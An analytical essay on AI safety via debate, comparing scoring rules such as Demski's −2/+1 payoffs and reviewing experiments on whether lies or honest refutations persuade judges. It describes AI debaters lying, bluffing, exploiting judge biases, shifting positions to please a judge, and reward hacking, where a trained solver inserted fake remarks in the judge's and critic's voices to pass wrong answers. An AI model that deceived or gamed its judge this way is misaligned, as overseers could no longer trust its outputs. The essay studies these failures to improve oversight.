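In Demski's kitten debate, the second AI has no honest reply left once the first AI has answered truthfully about Sally and the donuts. It can concede or falsely claim that Sally is allergic to cats. Suppose the judge will believe this claim, the debate stops after any given turn with probability *p* = 0.1, and the first AI exposes the lie with probability *d* = 0.9 if it gets another turn. The chance that the first AI gets another turn and exposes the lie is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. For simplicity, assume the second AI concedes if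 that happens.

The table gives the average number of points the second AI can expect from here on.

| Payoff rule | Concede | Lie | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict at the end, +1 for winning and −1 for losing | −1 | −0.62 | Lie |
| +1 for each convincing reply, −1 for each defeat | 0 | +0.19 | Lie |
| +1 for each convincing reply, −2 for each defeat | 0 | −0.62 | Concede |

The lie is worth −0.62 both in the 2018 game of Irving and colleagues (top row) and under Demski's rule (bottom row), but the two treat conceding differently. In the 2018 game, which has a single verdict, a player who concedes takes the full loss, so lying can't leave the player worse off than conceding, even if the lie almost never works. Under Demski's rule, a player who concedes loses nothing beyond what they have already lost.

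Demski also considered the rule in the middle row, which is zero-sum because each convincing reply moves one point from one player to the other. A liar gives back only the point it has just won if it is caught, and keeps that point if the debate stops first. Lying therefore earns 0.1 points on average when *p* is 0.1, even against an opponent who would expose every lie.

Under Demski's own rule, a convincing reply earns one point, and the player whose statement it defeats loses two. Conceding or giving an unconvincing reply earns nothing. Points add up over the debate, so a player who has already lied still risks two points the next time it lies, and its incentives late in the debate are the same as at the start. In the kitten debate, both AIs stand at −1 when the second one concedes. Each convincing reply lowers the players' combined score by one, so the game is not zero-sum.

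### When a reply pays

Demski argued from these particular numbers. A short calculation, which is not in his post, extends the reasoning to other payoffs. Let a convincing reply earn *R* and a defeat cost *L*, and let *q* be the chance that the opponent finds and uses a defeater if it gets another turn. A reply is then worth

*R* − (1 − *p*)*qL*

on average, so it pays when (1 − *p*)*q* is below *R*/*L*. After a defeat the player faces the same choice again, which makes the total gain or loss larger but doesn't change its sign.

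For a lie, *q* is *d*, and for an honest refutation it is *r*. If players use every defeater they find, a rule deters lies and still makes honest refutations worthwhile only when

(1 − *p*)*r* < *R*/*L* < (1 − *p*)*d*.

With Demski's payoffs, *R*/*L* is 1/2, so when *p* is 0.1, *r* must be below 0.556 and *d* must be above it. With equal payoffs, *R*/*L* is 1, and *d* would have to exceed 1.11. Equal payoffs therefore never deter a lie, because a probability can't exceed 1. Even Demski's payoffs can't make lying unprofitable if the chance of the debate stopping after each turn is as high as 1/2.

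A zero-sum rule with fixed stakes has *R* equal to *L*, because what one player gains from a reply the other loses. Demski said that some zero-sum rule might avoid the problem, though he didn't see how. One candidate is to double the stake on every turn, so that a player wins half as much from a reply as they would lose if it were defeated. But by the 21st reply the stake would be about a million times the original, and a player who could guess which turn was the last would win more on that turn than they had lost in the whole debate.

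The next table applies Demski's payoffs, with *p* at 0.1, to several values of *r* and *d*.

| *r* | *d* | Average value of a lie | Average value of an honest refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.62 | +0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.28 | −0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The rule does what Demski wanted only in the top row. When *r* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.4, players gain by both lying and refuting, so they keep attacking each other. When *r* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.4, players gain by lying, and honest players do better to keep quiet.

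In the bottom row, the result depends on what the players expect of each other. If each expects the other to be honest, they refute lies without fearing a dishonest answer, so nobody gains by lying. But if each expects a dishonest answer to every refutation, nobody refutes anything and lying is safe. Both patterns are self-sustaining, which is consistent with Shah's symmetry argument.

The condition also corrects Demski's estimate that lying had to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. The threshold must fall between *r* and *d*, however far apart they are. If *r* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.4, convincing lies are four times as hard to find as honest refutations, yet a lie still earns 0.28 points on average. If *r* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.6, the rule works even though the two values are close.

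A designer who knew *r* and *d* could move the threshold by changing the penalty. If *r* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.2, a penalty of two points is too small to deter lies, but a penalty of ten points works. But the same penalty has to work for every topic. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.4 in disputes about history, while *r* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.95 in disputes about physics. Lies are harder to find than refutations in both subjects, but *R*/*L* must be between 0.09 and 0.36 for history and between 0.54 and 0.855 for physics. Demski's ratio of 1/2 fails in both, and no single ratio works for both because the ranges do not overlap.

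A penalty can deter lies without also silencing honest refutations only if *r* is less than *d*, and a scoring rule can't create that gap.

### Using a difference in the number of arguments

The gap doesn't always show in *r* and *d* at first. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite interests each submit four historical examples, and the politician checks all eight. An economist who submits a false example loses immediately.

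Suppose 32 genuine examples support one economist and 8 support the other. Both can produce four, so the politician learns nothing when both do. But the politician can announce in advance a preference for examples from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

In a more general version, the politician ranks all possible submissions at random beforehand, and the economist with the higher-ranked submission wins. The right economist can make 35,960 sets of four from 32 examples, while the wrong one can make only 70 from 8. The wrong economist therefore has the highest-ranked set, and wins, about 0.2 percent of the time. If the politician had asked each for only one example, the wrong economist would win 20 percent of the time.

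Heckett and Conitzer prove that when debaters can't see each other's options, a scoring rule can keep the chance of error roughly inversely proportional to the ratio of the two sides' numbers of available arguments, and that no rule does better in general. When each debater knows the other's options, a different rule makes the chance of error fall much faster as the ratio grows. If both sides have the same number of arguments, the random ranking gives each an even chance of winning.

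This suggests a way around the symmetry argument in the earlier case, where a lie has a hundred defeaters and a true statement has only one. A perfect player finds a defeater either way, so *r* and *d* are both 1. Suppose the judge considers only replies that meet an arbitrary condition, drawn at random each turn, which one reply in twenty satisfies. The chance that at least one defeater qualifies is then 99.4 percent for a lie and 5 percent for a true statement, so the difference in the number of defeaters now produces a gap between *r* and *d*.

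In a free-text debate, though, a player could reword the same reply until it met the condition. The politician case avoids this because its examples come from a fixed list of historical events. The rule also helps the liar if misleading replies to true statements outnumber honest replies to lies, as one of Demski's commenters feared.

### The case for keeping debate zero-sum

Vojtech Kovařík argued that the payoffs must stay zero-sum. In his main example, quoted in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but carry a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but may do better to say nothing if confusion makes both debaters lose.

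The example works if the debater starts with an even chance of winning and mentioning the flaw causes confusion that spoils one debate in ten. The debater would win 55 percent of the remaining debates, or 49.5 percent of all debates, slightly less than the 50 percent it would win by staying silent. If a draw counts as half a win, mentioning the flaw raises its expected score to 54.5 percent.

Kovařík worried more broadly that whenever the debaters' interests are not fully opposed, they may leave each other's mistakes unchallenged to keep their combined score high. In a zero-sum game the combined score never changes, so a debater can't gain by sparing its opponent.

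Demski accepted that the example counts against penalties for inconclusive debates, though his rule has no such penalties. He also accepted that the wider concern applies to his game when the players are not already honest. He wrote that if there is always a convincing reply to anything, the game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by hurting the other but both do better if neither does. In Demski's game, a player can gain one point by making the opponent lose two. Unlike in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, the players take turns and can resign to stop their losses. A player who doubts the opponent's honesty would be wise to resign early.

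Shah described how this could let a lie stand. The first player opens with a lie. The second has an honest defeater but expects a dishonest reply to it, so using the defeater would earn one point and then probably lose two. The second player therefore concedes. Shah thought this worse than the zero-sum game, in which the second player would at least expose the lie. Demski agreed that it was "really bad". He wrote that to prevent it, the chance that an opponent finds and uses a dishonest defeater must be below 50 percent in every case, which he called "a pretty high bar".

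He added that a sufficiently honest population might meet this requirement, because a liar would fear having its second lie exposed too. This is the honest pattern in the bottom row of the table. But his argument assumes that the players are already mostly honest.

It would also be hard to tell from the debates which pattern training had reached. Under Demski's rule, honest players concede as soon as they can after an honest opening, because they have nothing to object to. Players that have learned to avoid the risk of objecting concede just as quickly after a false opening. The debates are short in both cases, so the model gets little practice at exposing dishonest objections in later turns.

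### What Demski defended and what he gave up

Demski pointed to two advantages of his rule for training. One is that feedback arrives at every turn. A statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next reply, so developers can train the model myopically, rewarding each statement only for its near-term results. Demski wanted the model to answer the current position honestly instead of planning many moves ahead. But the +1/−1 rule also gives feedback at every turn, so this advantage comes from scoring each exchange and doesn't require unequal payoffs. Shah made a similar point when he called the choice of zero-sum or non-zero-sum payoffs a separate question.

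The other advantage of Demski's game is that developers could penalise every lie caught by the imagined tool that detects deceptive reasoning inside a neural network. In the usual game, the second player is supposed to find a plausible lie when the first gives the best answer, so a penalty for lying could stop training from making progress. In Demski's game, the second player can resign instead. Demski noted that this advantage is fragile. If the rules require both players to give an answer before either may resign, the second may have to lie whenever the first answer is very good.

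Such a tool would be powerful even if it missed most lies. Under the +1/−1 rule, the lie about Sally's allergy gained 0.19 points on average. A tool that caught one lie in five and deducted one point each time would lower the liar's score by 0.2 points on average, just enough to outweigh that gain, provided it never flagged honest statements. The tool could work even if every statement had a defeater.

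By the end of the exchange, Demski no longer thought his payoffs solved the problem of endless argument. If a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, only an argument about training can support the rule. But that argument assumes that convincing lies are harder to find, in which case a liar should run out of them even without the rule. He concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for the −2/+1 rule to be useful. He still thought a dishonest player who keeps arguing could be a problem, but probably not one that these payoffs could help with.

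The numbers support him. With *p* at 0.1, the rule works only if *r* is below 0.556, and at that rate a liar has less than a 0.3 percent chance of finding ten convincing lies in a row. In the earlier example of long debates, where *r* was 0.99 and *d* was 0.999, *R*/*L* would have to fall between 0.891 and 0.899, and nobody could measure *r* and *d* precisely enough to choose a ratio in that range.

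Demski's rule may still have a smaller use in discouraging short bluffs. The bluffer who wins about 8 percent of debates under a single verdict, with *r* at one half and *d* at 1, loses 0.8 points on average with its first lie under Demski's payoffs.

### Charging players to continue

Barnes and Christiano introduced a scoring rule, which they call a recursion payment, to deter a dishonest debater from arguing in circles. It imposes a small penalty for choosing the next branch of a structured debate. Without it, the debate could go on indefinitely and never reach anything the judge could understand.

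At the end of each round, each debater says whether they are willing to accept a penalty to continue. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, the system picks one of them at random to choose.

This doesn't have to punish the honest debater, according to one of the researchers behind the rules, because the honest debater doesn't need to keep the debate going to show that an argument is circular. The judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it. When the liar makes a claim with only circular support, the honest debater gives a different answer and declines to spend points on continuing. If the liar declines too, the judge sees two competing answers and has no reason to believe the liar's. If the liar continues, it spends points without ever reaching a claim that wins. When the liar disputes an honest claim whose supporting argument terminates,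 the honest debater spends points to continue until the debate reaches something the judge can check.

Suppose each choice carries a penalty of 2 percent of the value of a win. An honest debater who needs six levels is penalized 12 percent and wins. A dishonest debater who goes around the circle fifty times is penalized the full value of a win. The researcher expected the same to hold for arguments that continue forever without repeating, such as the case for 2 + 2 = 5. An answer with only endless support would lose to one with a finite argument and draw with one that has no support.

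Unlike Demski's penalty, the payment doesn't depend on how often players find defeaters. Longer arguments require a larger total payment, so the rule helps when the truth has a short terminating argument and the lie has none. It fails if the honest argument is so long that the total payment exceeds what winning is worth. It also fails if the judge can be misled at the final step, since a dishonest debater would be willing to pay to get there.

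Kovařík's concern also applies here. If the payment goes to no one, both debaters have a small reason to leave a dispute unexplored. A designer could avoid this by giving the payment to the opponent, which would keep the game zero-sum.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Another of Barnes and Christiano's rules deals with exaggerated certainty. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the win goes to whoever's figure is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Training the debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to overstate their confidence.

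Under a proper scoring rule, a player gets the highest average score by stating the probability it believes. Barnes and Christiano score each debater by how strongly the result supports its probabilities over the opponent's, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the true outcome. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98 percent chance of being true and its opponent gives it 99.99 percent, the honest debater loses 0.02 points when the claim is true and gains 5.3 when it is false. If two of a hundred such claims are false, the honest debater wins only two debates but finishes about 8.6 points ahead.

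The designers must therefore train the debaters to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins. The game can remain zero-sum, with each debater's gain being the other's loss.

Debaters also need a way to express how answers depend on each other. A liar may rest its case on claims A and B when the honest debater knows they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each a 50 percent chance wouldn't show that they conflict. Barnes and Christiano have debaters state each probability on the assumption that the liar's previous answers were right. The honest debater gives A a 50 percent chance, then gives B a zero percent chance assuming A is true.

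Proper scoring removes the reward for overconfidence on claims whose truth the judge eventually learns. If an argument never reaches such a claim, the judge has no result to score. Proper scoring also helps little against obfuscated arguments, a limitation Barnes and Christiano acknowledge for all their rules. Suppose one claim in a thousand is false. The honest debater gives each claim a one in a thousand chance of being false, and the liar says one in ten thousand. The honest debater then scores only 0.0014 points more per debate on average, and the judge would need about 10,000 debates to distinguish this advantage clearly from chance.

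### Letting the judge say "I don't know"

Shah raised the possibility of letting the judge decline to choose, in which case the players would get either no reward or half each. He thought that even a one-statement debate would then let the judge settle any question whose answer comes with a proof the judge can check. The judge would accept answers with valid proofs and say "I don't know" to the rest.

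Demski replied that a single statement would just be the most convincing one available, which may have little to do with the truth. The judge who approves every "peaceful" delivery route never feels unsure, so would never use the option. The option helps only judges who can tell when they don't understand enough to decide.

Allowing a draw also changes what a losing debater tries to do. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might delay or create confusion to force a draw. They also noted that a debater with a 10 percent chance of winning has reason to raise any objection that offers a better chance. If a draw is worth half a win, a debater with a hopeless case can earn that half by leaving the judge confused, without having to persuade the judge of anything false.

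If neither player gets anything after an "I don't know", confusion no longer helps a player who was going to lose. But then Kovařík's honest debater keeps quiet about the flaw that is hard to explain. Making a draw worth something between nothing and half a win might reduce both problems. In the worked version of his example, the debater mentions the flaw as long as a draw is worth more than 5 percent of a win. A draw worth 10 percent would be enough, and a losing player would gain much less from confusion than if a draw were worth half a win.

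For someone who wants to use the answer, "I don't know" is safer than a false verdict. But a liar who can argue without end can still keep the judge from accepting a true answer.

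## Whether false replies are harder to make convincing: evidence from debates without training

Demski's payoffs help only where *r* is low and *d* is high. To measure *r* and *d* directly, a researcher would need questions with known answers, a debater trying to mislead, and a judge who gives an opinion before and after every reply. The experiments with debaters not trained to win debates each lack at least one of these, but they still give some idea of how well a first false reply does.

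### Debates about a passage the judge can't see

Some early encouraging results came from reading comprehension. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The questions were about a passage that the judge could not read. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the passage can point to that evidence, so *d* should be high.

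Later work made this result less impressive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of it came from finding evidence and not from better checking of arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. The comparison may also overstate debate's advantage, because an adviser forced to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse is a weak baseline. Lies about a hidden passage are often unusually easy to refute because a sentence in the passage contradicts them, while a dispute over whether a plan is safe may have no comparable evidence.

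### Objections to right and wrong answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, reports the experiments that come closest to counting *r* and *d*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, all of which software can mark. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Both then spoke simultaneously in each of two rounds, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

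The table gives rates calculated from the error figures that the researchers published for full debates.

| Debater / judge | Task | Critic objects to right answers | Critic objects to wrong answers | Judge rejects right answers | Judge rejects wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 1% | 78% | 0% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 3% | 49% | 1% | 53% |
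| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 5% | 73% | 5% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 4% | 47% | 5% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 16% | 63% | 12% | 57% |

If the last two columns stand in for *r* and *d*, the gap between them is large. Even in the bottom row, judges rejected wrong answers about five times as often as right ones.

But these critics' false objections were mistakes, not attempts to mislead. The instructions for the programming problems described a collaborative review and warned critics that they would lose if they disagreed with a solution the judge found correct. A critic that could win only by objecting would make more false objections and look for the ones most likely to convince the judge, so the figures for right answers are probably closer to a lower bound on *r* than to an estimate of it.

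The figures for *d* may be too low as well. The wrong answers were mistakes rather than deliberate lies, and the critic was a copy of the model that had made them. Another AI model reviewed the transcripts and found that in at least 85 percent of the cases where the critic wrongly agreed, it had accepted the proposer's interpretation of the problem without checking it. A debater facing a deliberate lie is less likely to share the misunderstanding.

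Taken at face value, the numbers are still a problem for Demski's rule. With a one in ten chance of stopping after each turn, his payoffs deter lies only if *d* is above 0.556. The Claude pair is just below that threshold, and the two pairs at the bottom are only slightly above it.

A good objection also needs a judge who will check it. The judge's score averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in the top three pairs, compared with a version of consultancy in which the adviser chose its own answer, and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once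 a critic had spoken. For the gpt-oss judge, the share of correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82 percent without a critic to 16–31 percent with one.

One gpt-oss debate shows how an honest objection can fail to convince the judge. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge replied that the program treats 0 as a special case, which it doesn't, and accepted the solution with 99 percent confidence. A few seconds of checking would have confirmed the flaw.

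The gain from debate also depends on the judge and its instructions. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the model that was debating, the gain fell from 14 points to about 3, because the stronger judge could spot more of the errors without a critic. With simpler instructions, the original judge could also spot more errors on its own, which cut the gain to about 7 points.

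False objections were more common on code than on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented rule is hard to make plausible when it has to fit several worked examples, while an invented account of what a program does can easily convince a reader who isn't running it. In one debate, a critic left out the step in which a correct program lowers a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the account.

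The speeches after the critic's opening had little effect. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Irving and colleagues had proposed checking whether a judge's opinion settles, and these judges' opinions had settled after one reply. In the weakest pair, the later speeches changed 13 percent of the verdicts, mostly toward accepting the solution, but the error rate barely changed.

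### Misleading rhetoric before human judges

Debaters who were trying to win did much better with false claims in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). The debates concerned four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent character chosen because readers of the story had often suspected them. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and said who was guilty.

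Every debate had six turns, three for each side, and the researchers planned what each turn should argue. Debaters could select and interpret facts but not invent them, so the lie about Sally's allergy would have broken the rules.

Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate per story and 64 altered versions. In each altered version, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use a single device: building everything around the facts stated first, committing a logical fallacy, using professional jargon, or adding length. On average, the devices moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show whether any one device worked.

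Being right helped less than that. The side accusing the real culprit won about 52 percent of all the debates. The false side won 37 percent of the debates in which it had the final turn, and the true side won 41 percent of those in which it did. If we treat these rates as the chance that a last reply succeeds, *r* is 0.37 and *d* is 0.41, so the two are nearly equal. This estimate is crude because people gave a single verdict at the end, so we don't know what they believed one turn earlier.

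The 8.6-point effect probably overstates how well such rhetoric could work against a live opponent. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so no debater answered the altered text. They also kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the altered side and moved none away from it. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how often a misleading reply works, but it doesn't measure how often an opponent could expose one.

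Without that help, only 30 percent of people who read an altered debate correctly identified the side that had used biased arguments. These readers chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else, but they were no better at naming the culprit. People also reported biased arguments in 49 percent of the unaltered debates and 55 percent of the altered ones, so many were seeing bias whether or not the researchers had added it.

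Some of the most effective misdirection relied on true details. In a story about a stolen necklace, heel marks pointed to the thief, but a colonel had a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the readers who explained their choice by physical evidence, 85 percent were right, compared with 25 percent of the others. Many of those who reasoned from opportunity focused on the pockets. A debater who mentions the pockets says nothing false, so this kind of dishonest defeater is hard to forbid. Readers who cited physical evidence did not do better in every story, and in one about a missing quarterback they did slightly worse than the rest.

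### Arguing for a side the model doesn't believe

A debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer isn't lying, and may argue just as well as its opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore measured what models believed before asking them to debate. They put 300 moral and other contested questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash several times in different words, and kept the 145 on which each model gave consistent answers. These four models then debated, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Each debater spoke three times, in about 200 words, and was not allowed to concede.

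All four models won more often when they defended the position they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Some of the questions are lopsided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model arguing for the bribe is arguing against its belief, but it also has the worse case, which a sincere believer in bribery would struggle to defend too. The debate judge also seems to have had firm views. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and orders, and on average picked the same answer about 85 percent of the time. If it shared most of the debaters' moral views, as seems likely for models built in similar ways, sincere arguments would have an advantage even if sincerity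 didn't affect how well anyone argued.

The result reversed when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without seeing the debate. It usually preferred arguments that went against the debater's belief, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate text, though they doubt that this idea from human psychology applies to AI. This result is more worrying than the first for a judge who scores each statement as it arrives, as in Demski's game.

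Arguing insincerely also hurt some models more than others. When debaters spoke in turn, the effect was fairly small for both o3, the best persuader of the four, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest, so it doesn't seem to depend simply on skill. When the researchers described a judge with opposing views and let a model choose its side, the model often abandoned its own position for the judge's. It rarely did this without the description.

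None of this gives a value for *r* or *d*, because the questions have no agreed answers. At most, it suggests that a model does somewhat worse over a whole debate when it argues insincerely, and that this disadvantage isn't visible in the individual arguments.

### Why the results differ

In the programming and puzzle experiments, a true reply to a false claim succeeded far more often than a false reply to a true one. In the detective debates, the two did about equally well. AI models judged the programming and puzzle experiments and people judged the detective debates, but the type of judge doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also showed the four plain debates to six AI models, which named the culprit in 13 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 37 of 72, and both results are close to chance.

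The task and the debaters' motives explain more. A judge who doubts an objection to a program can trace the program by hand. Readers of the detective debates had only the debaters' account of the story, so they could check nothing, and the researchers had picked a tempting false suspect. Michael and colleagues also hid the text and found that debate helped, so hidden information alone isn't the reason. It seems to matter whether the evidence settles the question once someone reveals it. A sentence in a passage can settle it, but a clue such as a suspicious pair of pockets leaves the reader weighing possibilities.

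Elsewhere the judge does seem to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found the contrast its title describes among judges who started with either a correct or a mistaken view. Its questions were hard because of their specialised content, not because they required long chains of reasoning. The paper also warns that some of its AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, which may partly explain the AI judges' mixed results.

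Results also conflict on whether speaking last helps. When debaters spoke in turn in Carro and colleagues' experiments, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six model pairings. This is what we would expect from Demski's analysis if each side can always find another convincing reply, but the second speaker also had the advantage of seeing its opponent's argument before every speech. In the detective debates, by contrast, people chose the first speaker about 61 percent of the time.

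People's preference for the first speaker could come partly from the stories. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so comparing the orders also means comparing two stories with two others. But the AI judges read the same four plain debates and sided with the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, while people sided with the first speaker in 51 of 72. With only four debates, this difference is only a hint. If it holds up, a dishonest debater would want to speak second before an AI judge but first before a human one, and a designer who tested a protocol only on AI judges could add safeguards to the wrong turn.

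### The first reply and the tenth

In all three recent experiments, the researchers decided when the debate ended. Elasky and colleagues allowed two rounds of speeches after the critic took its position, and nobody could change sides. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns, and Liu and colleagues planned all six turns in advance. No debater could keep going until it ran out of things to say, or resign once it had, as debaters can in the debates Shah and Demski disagree about.

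Measurements of a first reply don't settle that disagreement. The highest value of *r* in the table is 12 percent. If each new lie is as hard to find as the first and independent of it, the chance of finding three in a row is about one in 580, and endless argument is a minor problem. But if the successes all come from a few answers on which convincing lies are plentiful, a dishonest debater attacking one of those answers would still have convincing lies to tell at the tenth turn.

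The critic that repeated its faulty account of the counter is weak evidence for the more hopeful possibility. It offered no second objection, but it believed its first one and so had no reason to look for another. In the early physics debates of Barnes and colleagues, people who knew they were defending a wrong answer could keep going without a new lie by dodging questions.

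## Whether the advantage of honesty survives training

None of the debaters in those experiments had trained against its judge. Such training lets a debater learn which replies work on that judge, which could raise *r*, *d* or both.

In some earlier training experiments, debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend, so they couldn't learn to choose an honest one. For example, *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) used questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and assigned each debater an answer. Half the time, a debater had to defend the wrong one.

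### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah and Brown-Cohen, removed that restriction in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. It solved a competition-style mathematics problem as Alice, then read her solution and wrote a critique as Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge didn't learn during training.

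The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Neither the debaters nor the judge saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. Working alone, the judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without a critic, and also trained her on the true answers to get an approximate upper limit.

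| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this figure overstates the certainty because they treated several attempts at one problem as independent.

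The difference was larger after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to add remarks in the voices of the judge and of Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such remarks by 30 percent of the way through training. In one solution, she answered 128 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 704, added that "Bob can't find flaws", and won. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debate runs, Alice didn't develop these habits, her accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge kept telling right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

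Some of this stability may come from slower learning, because the learning rate was four times lower for debate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But her accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and then held, so she mostly didn't start cheating even though she had some time to do so.

Kenton and colleagues also saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues feared, in which players forget how to expose lies. They tested for cycling by matching each version of Alice and Bob against opponents from earlier and later in training. The gap was only 5 percent of the training run, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

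### What the critic learned

Bob came to bluff, as the 2018 payoffs encourage. He earned only what Alice lost, so his early concessions became rare even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of his role. By then about three quarters of Alice's answers were right, so an honest Bob would have conceded most debates.

Bob's bluffs seldom worked on the standard judge. Many of his better critiques pointed to steps that Alice had skipped. In others, he complained about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, and these occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority. In one debate, Alice correctly found the two values of *x* that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. Bob accused her of contradicting herself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through her algebra, saw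 that she had handled that case properly, and rejected the accusation.

This supports the difficulty assumption for a single reply to an argument that the judge can check. But the result depends on limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Even at 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

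Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate. More than half of Alice's answers were right even before training, so he must have been defeating most of her right answers, and *r* was close to 1. With a word limit, the same kind of critic rarely persuaded the same judge to reject a right answer. Under the difficulty assumption, honesty should protect right answers, but here much of that protection came from the word limit.

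A word limit can also hurt an honest critic. Bob might need three hundred words to explain a subtle error but only ten to make a false accusation, a problem the researchers acknowledge. Mathematics suits a word limit because a serious error can often be explained in a sentence or two. In one debate, Alice minimised an expression by assuming that a sum could reach its lower bound. Bob pointed out that no three positive numbers satisfying the conditions could produce that sum, and the judge confirmed it.

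To see how good a critic Bob could become, Kenton and colleagues stopped training Alice and trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. The value of *d* depends on a debater's skill at convincing the judge, which can develop long after the debater has learned to recognise a lie.

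Another experiment suggests that persuasion carries over to new problems more easily than mathematics does. The researchers repeated the critic-free training on a fifth of the problems. A model trained on the true answers did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller for a model trained to satisfy the judge. The researchers attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

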